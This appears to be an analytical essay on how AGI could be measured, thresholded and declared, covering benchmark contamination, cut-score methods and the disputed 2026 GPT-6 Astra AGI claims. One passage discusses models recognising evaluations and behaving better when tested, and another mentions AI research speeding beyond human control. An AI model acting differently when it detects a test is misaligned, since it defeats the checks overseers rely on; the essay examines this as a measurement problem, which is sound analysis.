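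No single set of weights is correct, but some comparisons don't depend on the weights. In *A Definition of AGI*, GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten domains, so no choice of positive weights could put GPT-4 ahead. Whether GPT-5 ranks above an ordinary adult does depend on the weights, because the adult is much better at remembering yesterday's conversation and probably worse at mathematics.

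Chilson and Schwitzgebel acknowledge that a single scale leaves out less information when abilities are strongly correlated. This is why the Epoch Capabilities Index works fairly well for comparing models with each other, but not for comparing them with people.

Odd errors can still justify rejecting a system. If one in every thousand of its prescriptions contains a mistake that no pharmacist would make, a hospital has to deal with those mistakes whether or not the system counts as intelligent. An assessor should also take note when such failures occur across many kinds of task, because a general system is supposed to handle a wide range of them.

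### If only performance matters

A functionalist would reply to the sceptic that only performance matters, in line with Morris and colleagues' first principle. On this view, the sceptic is mistaken to worry that a model's 90% doesn't reflect the same ability as a person's 90%, because the model still got 90% of the questions right.

The reply works well when the test is a fair sample of the work. Suppose an accountancy firm has a system prepare 1,000 tax returns, chosen at random from its clients' files, and finds errors in five of them. The firm can expect a similarly low error rate in the next 1,000, as long as the law and the clients stay much the same. It needs no theory of intelligence to draw this conclusion, and the sceptic's argument doesn't weaken it.

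A score for general ability also covers tasks that nobody has tested, so an assessor needs a reason to expect that a system which does well on the tested tasks will do well on others. For people, psychologists have established correlations that provide this reason, and a functionalist needs something similar for machines.

This evidence still helps an assessor, because it doesn't have to show that machines think like people. If scores reliably predict how AI systems perform on new work, assessors can use them for that purpose even if the tests don't measure the same thing in the same way in people and machines (measurement invariance). "Human level" would then mean only that a system did as well as people on the stated tasks. It wouldn't justify the other assumptions people make about a person with the same score.

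### Tests designed for AI

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that human tests are calibrated to a particular population, and that it is an "ontological error" to read a model's results as evidence of human-like traits. They want researchers to design and validate tests specifically for AI.

There are practical reasons to design tests specifically for AI. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* cites research in which major language models refused to answer about 30% of the questions on standard human scales, and translating a question shifted scores by 5–20%. But the paper's own questionnaire was designed for language models, and the models' descriptions of themselves still failed to match their behaviour, so an AI-specific test needs as much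 validation as any other.

Tests given only to AI also can't show that a system has reached human level, because that requires comparing it with people on the same tasks. Developers would need invariance between different kinds of models too, because a test that suits one company's models may be unfair to another's, as the dispute over ARC-AGI-3's harnesses showed.

As a compromise, Freiesleben suggests starting from an established theory of human abilities, such as CHC, and revising it as results come in. This keeps words such as "reasoning" close to their ordinary meaning, which matters because people who read that a model can reason will expect of it what they would expect of a person. People who reason well, for example, also tend to have good working memory. If a model does extremely well at reasoning and badly at working memory, either the tests are faulty or the theory doesn't describe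 models.

Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, because benchmark design is still immature. That is sensible for a single odd result but would be risky as a general habit, because researchers who adjusted every test until the results looked human would find a human pattern whether or not the models had one.

### Leaked questions, faulty answers and recognised tests

Even a well-designed test can give wrong results in practice. One cause is contamination, which happens when a model's training data include the test questions or close copies. If a model has memorised a share c of the questions and answers the rest with accuracy p, its score is:

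c + (1 − c)p

A model with a true accuracy of 50% that has memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions scores 60%, which ranks it above a better model that has memorised nothing and scores 55%. Developers can look for contamination by writing new questions of the same difficulty and checking whether the score falls. Kearns cites studies in which rephrasing questions, or swapping the names in arithmetic problems, changed models' results a lot.

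Errors in the questions or answers are another cause. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. The update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Hard questions are probably more likely to contain mistakes that go unnoticed, because few people can check them. Errors in the answer key also lower the best systems' scores the most, because those systems are the most likely to give a correct answer that is marked wrong.

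A benchmark can have both contamination and faulty items. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

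OpenAI picked those 138 because models struggled with them, so the percentage doesn't apply to the whole set. But it still amounts to at least 82 of the 500 problems, or about 16%. A programmer who solved everything correctly might therefore score only about 84%. A model that remembered the expected solutions could score higher, so a better score near the top of the scale might reflect memory rather than skill.

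The last threat is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* cites a 2024 study of personality questionnaires in which models gave more socially desirable answers as they worked through the questions. The shift reached 1.2 standard deviations, enough to move an average respondent to about the 88th percentile, and was larger in more capable models. The researchers attributed it to models detecting from the questions that they were being evaluated.

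Recognising a test could raise or lower a model's ability score, since the model might try harder or hold back. This is a more serious problem for tests of propensity, because a system that behaves well only when it recognises a test would look safe. An assessor can disguise the same tasks as ordinary work and compare the results. A difference would suggest that recognition affects behaviour, but no difference proves little if the model also recognised the disguised tasks.

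### From scores to results in the world

Showing that the tests have predictive validity would answer much of the sceptic's case, but there is little direct evidence that they do. Gignac and Szodorai suggest judging AI systems by their contribution to scientific progress, productivity and quality of life, but admit that suitable outcomes are hard to choose because people use AI for so many purposes.

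Software offers some indirect evidence. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise correspondingly. If both increases applied to the same developers, each release would involve more than twice as much coding as before (2.8 ÷ 1.3).

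A benchmark that measures how well a model writes code could predict the rise in activity but be of little use for predicting releases. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code, fix what breaks and persuade people to use the result. Faster coding doesn't speed up those steps, and it may add to the reviewing. The extra activity might also have gone into experiments or maintenance, which can be valuable without leading to a release.

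The study measures the effects of AI tools but doesn't compare models with different test scores, so it cannot establish whether a higher score leads to more releases. It does show that the apparent effect of the tools depends heavily on which outcome is measured. A company would think the tools had transformed its work if it counted lines of code, but might see no change if it counted downloads.

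### What a validation study would have to show

A validation study needs a claim precise enough to be wrong. "This system is nearly general" is too vague. A better claim would be that systems which score above 80 can do a bookkeeper's work for a month, with no more supervision and no more serious errors than a newly hired bookkeeper. The researchers would have to publish this claim, and the rule for calculating the score, before they saw any outcomes. They would then need to show several things:

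1. The tasks cover the work, including the messages, interruptions and unclear requests, and independent experts have checked the answers.
2. Repeated runs give similar scores, and the test can separate the systems that people actually have to choose between.
3. New and rephrased questions give much the same results as the originals, as do tasks disguised as ordinary work.
4. Scores correlate with other tests of the same ability more than with tests of unrelated ones, including among models with similar training.
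5. People and systems with the same total score do about equally well on each type of question, if the claim compares the two.
6. Scores predict later performance in real jobs that played no part in designing the test.

A readiness score also has to predict performance better than simple alternatives do. Newer models tend to be better at most things, so almost any test score will correlate with success at work. If a model's release date predicts that success just as well, the readiness score has no added predictive value.

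Finding enough independent systems would be difficult. Suppose researchers test twelve models with little in common and find a correlation of 0.5 between score and job performance. The 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.1 to 0.83, so the true relationship could be very strong or absent. Adding fifty variants of the same twelve models would narrow the calculated interval but provide little new evidence.

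The relationship between test scores and job performance could also change when developers adopt new training methods or start optimizing for the test. Researchers would have to set the scoring rule on models released before a certain date, then test it on later ones. They would need to repeat the check with each new generation and give most weight to systems whose scores don't match their job performance.

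## Where to draw the line for general intelligence

Even if a validation study shows that a readiness score predicts how well AI systems do new work, anyone who wants to call a system "general" must still decide what score is high enough. The word is vague, so no score is the obvious boundary, and an assessor needs a reason for choosing one. Every test also has some error, so a system can end up on the wrong side of even a well-chosen boundary.

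### One more task

A single grain of wheat isn't a heap, and adding one grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one. It seems to follow that a million grains aren't a heap either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) credits this puzzle to Eubulides, in the fourth century BC. The same argument works for AI. Take a list of 10,000 varied cognitive tasks that people can do:

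1. A system that can do only one of the tasks is not general.
2. If a system that can do some number of the tasks is not general, then a system that can do those and one more is not general either.
3. Therefore, a system that can do all 10,000 is not general.

The conclusion is absurd. The argument also works in reverse. If we start with a system that can do everything and remove one task at a time, we eventually have to count even a pocket calculator as general. So the second premise must be wrong somewhere, but nobody can say where.

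Philosophers disagree about why. Epistemicists believe that vague words have sharp boundaries that we can't discover. On their view, the 7,312th task might be the one that makes a system general, but we could never learn this by testing. Supervaluationists believe that a vague word's meaning leaves its boundary open within limits. They count a statement as true only if it is true wherever one could reasonably draw the line.

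If the line for general intelligence could reasonably be drawn anywhere from 6,000 to 9,000 tasks, a system that can do 9,500 is general, a system that can do 3,000 is not, and there is no fact of the matter about one that can do 7,500. But wherever the line is drawn, some system is the first to cross it. So it can be true that there was a first AGI even though no particular system was definitely the first. People could argue for years about which one it was, even if they all had the same evidence.

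The standard puzzle about vague words also assumes that a single dimension decides whether the word applies, as height does for "tall". Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that general intelligence has one. If they are right, the assessor's job is harder, because the boundary depends on which tasks a system masters first, and the assessor has to choose a scale before choosing a point on it. For example, a system whose first 5,000 tasks are all about language is less general than one that can do 5,000 tasks of every kind.

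A word can be useful without an exact boundary. The textbook chapter LibreTexts' *Drawing the Line* points out that there is no exact moment when day becomes night, but 2 p.m. is day and 2 a.m. is night. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks accept in a February 2026 comment in *Nature* that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary" but say that we can still recognise clear cases. People have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't, but the leading systems of 2026 aren't much like either, so the clear cases don't help much in classifying them.

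The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers at the bottom can sensibly plan for being inside the cloud, though they won't be able to tell which step takes them into it. The concept becomes less useful as we approach the edge, and Ord thinks it is already "a bit misty". Toner, in *The term AGI is almost useless*, also compares AGI to a cloud but says we are now inside it, because the best systems meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'.

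### A line that people agree to draw

The main reply to the sorites argument is that a line can be useful without marking a natural break. The age of majority is the usual example. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court barred the death penalty for crimes committed before age 18. The Court acknowledged that the qualities that distinguish juveniles from adults "do not disappear when an individual turns 18", but concluded that "a line must be drawn".

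They also explained why they preferred a fixed rule to letting jurors consider each offender's maturity. A brutal crime could make jurors overlook a defendant's youth, and even expert psychologists have trouble telling passing immaturity from lasting depravity. Similarly, an assessor who has just watched an AI system prove a new theorem may give too little weight to its failure to remember yesterday's instructions. Setting the threshold before the test protects against this error.

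A stipulated line can still be in the wrong place. Before *Roper* set the age line for the death penalty at 18, four justices had drawn it at 16 in another case, and the Death Penalty Information Center reports that newer neuroscience suggests 18 may be too low. The best place for a line also depends on its purpose. According to the appendices to *Roper*, Alabama let people vote at 18 but required jurors to be 19.

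The comparison with an age limit is imperfect. A birth certificate establishes a person's age, which practice can't change, but a developer can train a system to pass a published threshold. Age limits also apply to millions of people, so assessing each person individually would be expensive. Only a few AI systems will come close to any threshold for generality, so assessors can examine each one at length and have less reason to rely on one number.

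### What would show a natural break

A line for general intelligence has to be stipulated unless AI systems change abruptly at some point, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* that they won't. The builders of the atomic bomb knew they had succeeded when it exploded, but Narayanan and Kapoor see no capability threshold for AGI that has special significance. They expect the economic effects to take decades because businesses need time to reorganise around a new technology.

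A sudden rise in one score is not enough to show that general intelligence has a sharp threshold. The best ARC-AGI-3 score in the neutral harness rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in about six months, but the test's squared scoring rule exaggerates such changes because a system that doubles its efficiency can quadruple its score. The evidence would be stronger if scores on several unrelated tests jumped together, few systems scored in between, and the gap remained after assessors changed the scoring.

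Even a sudden change in what a system can do unaided might have a gradual cause. Suppose a project has 100 steps, and the system has to get every one right without help:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of finishing the project |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

A manager would see a useless system become a dependable one, although its success rate at each step had only risen steadily. The jump also comes earlier for shorter projects. At 95% per step, the system already finishes 60% of ten-step projects. The jump therefore depends partly on the work, though it may still matter a great deal to the manager.

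Self-improvement could produce a more natural boundary. Suppose an AI system makes an improvement to itself of size 1, which lets it make another of size r, then another of size r², and so on. If r is less than 1, the total is:

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

The total is 2 when r is 0.5 and 10 when r is 0.9. Once r reaches 1, the total has no limit, at least until something outside this simple model constrains it. The threshold at r = 1 therefore follows from the model and doesn't have to be chosen. To look for this kind of threshold, researchers could measure whether each round of AI-assisted research makes the next round's gains larger or smaller.

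Narayanan and Kapoor expect bottlenecks such as computing costs and slow data collection to prevent runaway self-improvement, but they acknowledge that they could be wrong and recommend early warning systems. They also point out that definitions of AGI don't capture the threshold for it. A system could match people at most tasks without being able to improve itself much, or the reverse.

Toner suggests other changes that could matter in this way, including AI as adaptable as people and AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. An assessor could test for self-sufficiency by withdrawing human help and recording how often it has to be restored. But no finite trial can show that a system will never need help. If requests for help come at random and a system goes twelve months without one, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is still about one request every four months.

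### How examiners choose a pass mark

Without a natural break, somebody has to choose the cut score. Medical educators do this regularly, and *Reconsidering the Cut Score of Korean National Medical Licensing Examination* describes the task as policy-making rather than a mathematical technique. Examiners can choose from more than 30 methods. In the Angoff method, one of the most widely used, a panel of judges imagines a borderline candidate, someone only just good enough to pass, and estimates the chance that this candidate would answer each question correctly. *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* explains that judges who find this difficult can picture 100 borderline candidates and estimate how many would get the question right.

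Here are three judges' invented estimates for a four-question pharmacy exam:

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 80 | 85 | 85 |
| 2 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| 3 | 60 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 30 | 20 | 70 | 40 |
| **Total** | **250** | **200** | **255** | **235** |

The judges expect a borderline candidate to get 2.35 questions right on average, so the cut score is 2.35 out of 4, or about 59%. But they disagree a lot about question 4. Under the procedure in *Establishing a minimum passing score for the rating scale in simulation training*, judges whose estimates differ by more than 30 points have to justify them until they agree. Suppose Judge C initially assumed that every student learns about a rare drug interaction, but lowers the estimate to 40 after hearing from the others that most courses leave it out. The cut score then falls to 2.25, or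 about 56%.

*Insights into the Angoff method* cites a study in which discussion of this kind brought the judges' estimates closer together but no closer to the proportion of candidates who actually answered correctly. According to *An inexpensive retrospective standard setting method based on item facilities*, judges may also imagine very different borderline candidates, and specialists may not know what to expect outside their own subject. Some medical educators think it practically impossible to estimate these probabilities.

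Examiners at least have experience to draw on. A pharmacy lecturer has taught hundreds of students, remembers some who barely passed, and can compare the estimates with real results. Nobody has similar experience with borderline general AI systems, because people don't agree on which systems count as general. Judges would also have to know which tasks are easy for such a system. Borderline students usually get the simple questions right and the hard ones wrong, but an AI system can solve a research problem yet miscount the chairs in a photograph.

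Asking judges to imagine 100 borderline machines doesn't help much either. If the machines are all copies of a few models, it may be that all or none of them can remember a conversation overnight. One judge might also picture a machine that could replace an office worker, while another pictures a fast learner that knows nothing about offices, and the average of their estimates would be a precise number that described neither machine.

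The judges could instead picture a borderline person, such as a new bookkeeper who only just keeps the job, and require the machine to score as well as that person would. This could work for a particular occupation, provided that equal scores mean the same thing for people and machines. For general intelligence, it is hard to say who would be borderline, since nearly everyone counts as generally intelligent.

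Burr, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Standard setting anchor statements*, describe a way to set a pass mark without imagining a borderline candidate. Judges rate how important it is for candidates to know the answer to each question, rather than how hard a borderline group would find it. Two groups, of seven and eight judges, tried both methods on the same two 100-question tests. Rating importance suits machines better, because a pharmacist can say how important it is to notice an allergy without knowing anything about AI. But the pharmacist is judging what is important in pharmacy, and for a system with no stated job, the judges would first have to agree on what the abilities were important for.

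### Good systems that fail and poor ones that pass

Examiners distinguish between the standard, which is a boundary on the scale of true ability, and the passing score, which is a point on the scale of observed scores. *Standard setting* attributes this distinction to Kane. By chance, a system can meet the standard but miss the passing score, or the reverse.

Suppose general intelligence requires a minimum in each of ten abilities (a conjunctive rule), with the passing score equal to the standard. A system's true ability is one standard error above the minimum in all ten, so it deserves to pass. If the errors follow a bell curve, it passes any one test with a probability of 0.84. If the errors are also independent, the chance that it passes all ten is:

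0.8413¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

A system that meets the standard in everything therefore fails the assessment 82% of the time. Its chance of passing rises from 18% to about 46% if the errors on each pair of tests have a correlation of 0.5, as they might if the same harness caused some of the errors. If the errors are independent, a system would have to be about 2.3 standard errors above every minimum to have a 90% chance of passing.

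Developers who know this have good reason to ask for another attempt. But if they can take each test several times and keep only the best result, a system that falls below the minimum becomes likely to pass. The table compares the system described above with one whose true scores are one standard error below the minimum in all ten abilities, assuming fresh questions and independent errors on every attempt.

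| Attempts at each test, best one counts | Good system passes all ten | Poor system passes all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 0.000001% |
| 2 | 77% | 0.0005% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 0.4% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 14% |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 73% |

A system that falls short in every ability will probably pass every test at least once if it gets twenty attempts at each. A reader who sees only the best results can't distinguish it from a good one. Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported a 99% result on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, but they reran low-scoring games and kept the better score, which is a milder form of the same problem.

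Averaging the attempts is much better than picking the best one. The average of four independent attempts has half the standard error of a single attempt, so the good system is two standard errors above each minimum and passes all ten tests 79% of the time. With nine attempts, it passes about 99% of the time, while the poor system almost never passes. But the assessor has to fix the number of attempts in advance, because a developer who can stop whenever the average looks good is again choosing the best result.

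### Declaring too early or too late

More testing reduces both kinds of mistake but can't eliminate them, so an assessor also needs to know which one is worse. Let p be the probability that a system meets the standard, E the cost of declaring it general when it isn't, and L the cost of failing to declare it general when it is. Declaring has an expected cost of (1 − p)E, and waiting has an expected cost of pL. Declaring is therefore the better choice when:

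p > E / (E + L)

Suppose the declaration would trigger extra security checks, and missing a necessary check would do nine times as much harm as running a needless one. The checks should begin once the probability that the declaration is correct is above 10%. If the declaration would instead end a business partner's rights, a mistaken declaration might do nine times as much harm as a delayed one, so the parties should wait until the probability is above 90%. At 50%, the checks should begin but the partner should keep its rights. Aguilera Briones similarly argues that a definition meant to trigger protection early can tolerate false positives that would be unacceptable in one meant to settle a legal claim.

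In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that Microsoft would keep some of its special access to OpenAI's technology only until OpenAI declared AGI and an expert panel verified the claim, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. An early declaration could therefore have deprived Microsoft of access it had paid for, and a late one could have bound OpenAI for too long. People can make declaring AGI actionable by writing it into a contract or a law, although Narayanan and Kapoor claim that it is "not an actionable event". They are right that the label doesn't change what a system can do.

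They also see strong incentives to declare AGI early. A company that claims AGI may attract customers, staff and investors, and one that has promised it may suffer if it never arrives. A premature claim harms others, such as a firm that replaces its bookkeepers with a system that can't do the job. False alarms can also make people ignore a later, correct warning.

Declaring AGI late leaves people less time to prepare. Ord expects the uncertainty about when AI will transform society to last until the change is under way, when only hasty responses will be possible. In his analogy, hikers rope themselves together for the low visibility in a cloud, and they can do this without agreeing on where the cloud begins. People can likewise take easy precautions well before anyone is ready to declare AGI.

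Declarations can also come late because people keep raising the standard. *Scientific American* describes how chess stopped counting as a sign of real intelligence after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Raising the standard can be fair, since Deep Blue showed that a program could win at chess and do nothing else, which made chess a poor test of generality. But an assessor who learns this from one system should apply the new standard to the next system. Aguilera Briones would fault a definition whose threshold anyone could change after seeing the results.

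### Grey zones, several lines or none

An assessor could use two cut scores and leave a grey zone between them. With a standard of 70 and a standard error of 5, for example, systems above 80 would pass, systems below 60 would fail, and the rest would need more testing. Quadrupling the number of independent questions would halve the standard error and narrow the grey zone to between 65 and 75.

More testing can't remove a grey zone that comes from vagueness. If people reasonably disagree about whether 70% of human tasks is enough, measuring the 70% perfectly won't settle the disagreement. An assessor should therefore say whether a result is in doubt because the measurement is imprecise, which calls for more data, or because the threshold is vague, which calls for a decision. Assessors also have to choose the edges of the grey zone, but a mistake there is less serious because it moves a system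 between "yes" and "undecided" rather than between "yes" and "no".

Several graded lines, as in the Google DeepMind levels, similarly make a mistake less serious. A system that narrowly misses one grade gets the grade below, and if each grade has only modest consequences, a wrong grade matters little. With more lines, more systems will be close to one, so there will be more disputes, though less will be at stake in each.

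The remaining option is to draw no line. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, says general intelligence does not exist. She argues that abilities can conflict, as in young children, who learn quickly and flexibly but are bad at long-term planning. Toner would rather people name the specific milestone they mean, such as fully automated AI research.

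These milestones also have borderline cases. Research may or may not count as fully automated if a person still approves the budget. But such cases are easier to settle when everyone knows why the milestone matters. If the concern is that AI research could speed up beyond human control, the person approving the budget matters only if they understand the work well enough to stop it. The term "general" does not imply a similar purpose, so anyone who needs a yes or no for a contract or a law has to decide what the assessment is for as well as where to draw the line.

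## Who declares that the line has been crossed

Nobody has the job of deciding whether an AI system has crossed the threshold for AGI. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the most prominent people to say that AGI had arrived were OpenAI's president and the chief executive of the company that made the model's chips.

### What Brockman and Huang said

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He emphasized Astra's ability to operate a computer, which he described as almost a "universal connector" in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. Earlier models needed a custom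 link to each program, and many programs offer no way to make one.

Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that OpenAI did not formally claim to have reached AGI in its launch materials. But Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that the same post mentioned the 100,000 or more Nvidia chips used in training and the 400,000 to come. Nvidia had also put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, so Huang stands to gain if people believe him. That doesn't make him wrong, but it is a reason to ask for evidence, and Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports that he offered neither a specific definition nor any further evidence. Earlier on the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist,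 Jakub Pachocki, had published an essay calling for extreme caution.

Accounts differ on whether Brockman had a definition in mind. The Next Web says he used OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans", but the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither man had specified a definition, test or threshold. The disagreement matters little, because the phrase doesn't supply a test or threshold either. Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asks in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) which humans the phrase refers to, what the system must be smarter at, and which tools it may use. Brockman told Stratechery that people have their own definitions of AGI. He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would agree on, but it hadn't worked out that way.

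### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September the AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal, compared Astra's published results with tests and frameworks that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950. It found "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". This problem is older than today's models, and a survey at the field's 2020 conference covered proposals ranging from conversation to making coffee. Brockman and Huang therefore had no standard test to cite, though either could have chosen one of the proposed tests and named it.

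The evidence for Astra is uneven. ARC Prize ran the ARC-AGI-3 tests itself, so those scores are the best independent evidence that Astra can learn unfamiliar tasks. OpenAI reported other scores, including 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests multi-step business workflows. The Society's table has only evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, a test of whether a program can create something that its design doesn't explain. Nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions. Some of the older proposals also require a body, and none of the Astra results the Society lists involves a robot.

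The AGI Society also warns against giving one system credit for another's work. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra then helped to formalise and verify it. If the proof is correct, it is evidence about what OpenAI can build, but it shows much less about whether Astra is AGI.

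### Ten tasks and a pass mark of eight

One of the proposed tests has a pass mark and a deadline. Gary Marcus is a prominent critic of current AI, and Miles Brundage was OpenAI's Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness before he left the company. On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published a bet on whether AI could do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. They say that the tasks run from things ordinary adults can do to the limits of human ability:

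| Standard | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes; understand a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; translate mathematical proofs into a form that software can check |

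The list draws on Marcus's earlier proposals but drops physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Developers can't use ten completely separate systems, but they may adapt a system to each task at reasonable cost. Judges whom both men accept will decide the outcome. If AI completes fewer than eight of the tasks, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. If it succeeds, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. On the money alone, the bet would be worth taking for Brundage only if he put the probability of success above 20,000/22,000, or about 91%.

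A system that did everything in the first two rows and nothing in the third would score six and fail. To pass, it would have to do at least two of the four hardest tasks, which hardly any person could. Forrester, the consultancy that called Astra "competent AGI", objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence. That objection is reasonable if someone treats eight out of ten as the minimum for AGI, but Marcus and Brundage agreed only that eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus cited the criteria in his reply to Huang. They support him if he means that strong evidence is missing, but a score below eight would not by itself show that Astra isn't AGI.

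Astra has done some things that resemble tasks on the list. It learned the ARC-AGI-3 games quickly, although those are much simpler than most commercial video games. It also helped formalise the Navier–Stokes proof, but a later clarification of the mathematics task requires success on 20 papers out of 20. A system with a 95% chance of success on each paper would succeed on all 20 only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

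### The case for the claim and the case against it

Astra's supporters can point to progress on several old objections to AI. Astra works through the ordinary screen, whereas critics used to say that AI needed a special interface for every program. Business Standard reports that it took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 75 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and succeeded more often. Astra also won new games in fewer moves than the typical human tester, although critics had said that AI could not learn anything unfamiliar. It has solved nearly all of a set of research-level mathematics problems as well. A person with all these abilities would seem generally intelligent to almost anyone.

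Forrester makes the most disciplined case that the line has been crossed, because it published its criteria in August 2025, 13 months before applying them. It defines AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating, and building its own tools. It found that Astra wrote software libraries nobody had requested to help it solve the games, and that it learned during a session but retained nothing afterwards. Forrester considered collaboration the weakest of the three abilities, calling it "the thin leg".

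Forrester's verdict is still more generous than the evidence. Forrester writes that Astra is barely over the threshold on two of the three criteria, then says it meets the definition. The first stage also requires a system to carry out connected tasks over days, but Forrester's post gives no result for this. The stage requires effective work only within a specific domain and under close supervision, which many people would call narrow.

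Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was very confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Such an example would refute the claim that Astra matches all human cognitive abilities, but not a claim that it matches most of them. Johnson argues that nobody can judge the claim without a stable definition.

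Astra's test results are a more damaging objection. OpenAI's own figures imply that Astra fails more than half of AutomationBench. Live Science reports that Astra and Sol both scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's general index, and that Astra ranked below Sol on that company's version of GDPval, a test of professional work. If AGI arrived with Astra, the model should be better than Sol at a broad range of tasks. These results suggest that it is much better in some areas and worse in others.

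On the public evidence, Astra meets some lenient definitions of AGI but hasn't been shown to meet the demanding ones. Marcus had good reason to complain of "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat" (quoted by Forrester), but his reply would have been stronger if someone had scored Astra under *A Definition of AGI*, which he helped to write.

### One claim under six kinds of definition

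More test results would not have ended this argument, because the two sides disagree about what the results have to show. Aguilera Briones offers a framework for analysing such disputes, sorting definitions by what they count as an achievement and then checking whether one deliberately simple claim would hold under each kind. The claim is that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

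| Kind of definition | What counts as an achievement | Does it certify the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance-based | Doing tasks well | Yes |
| Economic | Replacing human labour | Undecided without evidence that AI has replaced workers |
| Capability ontology | A place in a scheme of capabilities | No |
| Psychometric | A profile of mental abilities | No |
| Skill acquisition | Learning new tasks efficiently | No |
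| Deflationary | Nothing, because it rejects the yes-or-no question | Refuses to answer |

The claim sounds convincing because it combines a strict standard with a loose one. *A Definition of AGI* requires a system to match "a well-educated adult" across all ten domains. The claim uses the same comparison but only for "many tasks", so readers who remember the original definition may think the system has met it.

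The framework also scores each definition on five criteria for how well it could settle a public dispute. The scores are ordinal, so they rank the definitions but don't measure how far apart they are. Part of the aim is to expose choices that a definition leaves unstated, such as which people and tasks it refers to.

A separate governance audit covers who wrote a definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system meets the definition, whether outsiders can verify this, and who may revise the definition. The September claims do badly on these questions. Huang had a financial interest and named no definition for anyone to verify. Forrester published its definition in advance but applied it itself, and the post announcing the verdict includes an invitation to book a guidance session.

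The table of verdicts is a demonstration and has not been validated. Aguilera Briones chose, grouped and scored the definitions and also designed the test claim. He acknowledges that other people need to apply the framework independently. Another assessor might group the definitions differently or decide that the claim meets a different one. The evidence also dates from 2024 and 2025, when the best competition entry on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24%. An assessor who repeated the exercise with Astra would have much stronger evidence of skill acquisition, though ARC Prize, which defines AGI in terms of skill acquisition, still does not claim that Astra is AGI.

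### Values in the definition

Aguilera Briones doubts that more evidence will end the disagreement, because the word "intelligence" both describes a system and praises it. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) makes the same point by calling intelligence a "thick concept", a term from philosophy. Health is also a thick concept, since calling someone healthy both reports facts about their body and says that its condition is good. Two doctors who agree on every measurement can therefore still disagree about whether a patient is healthy.

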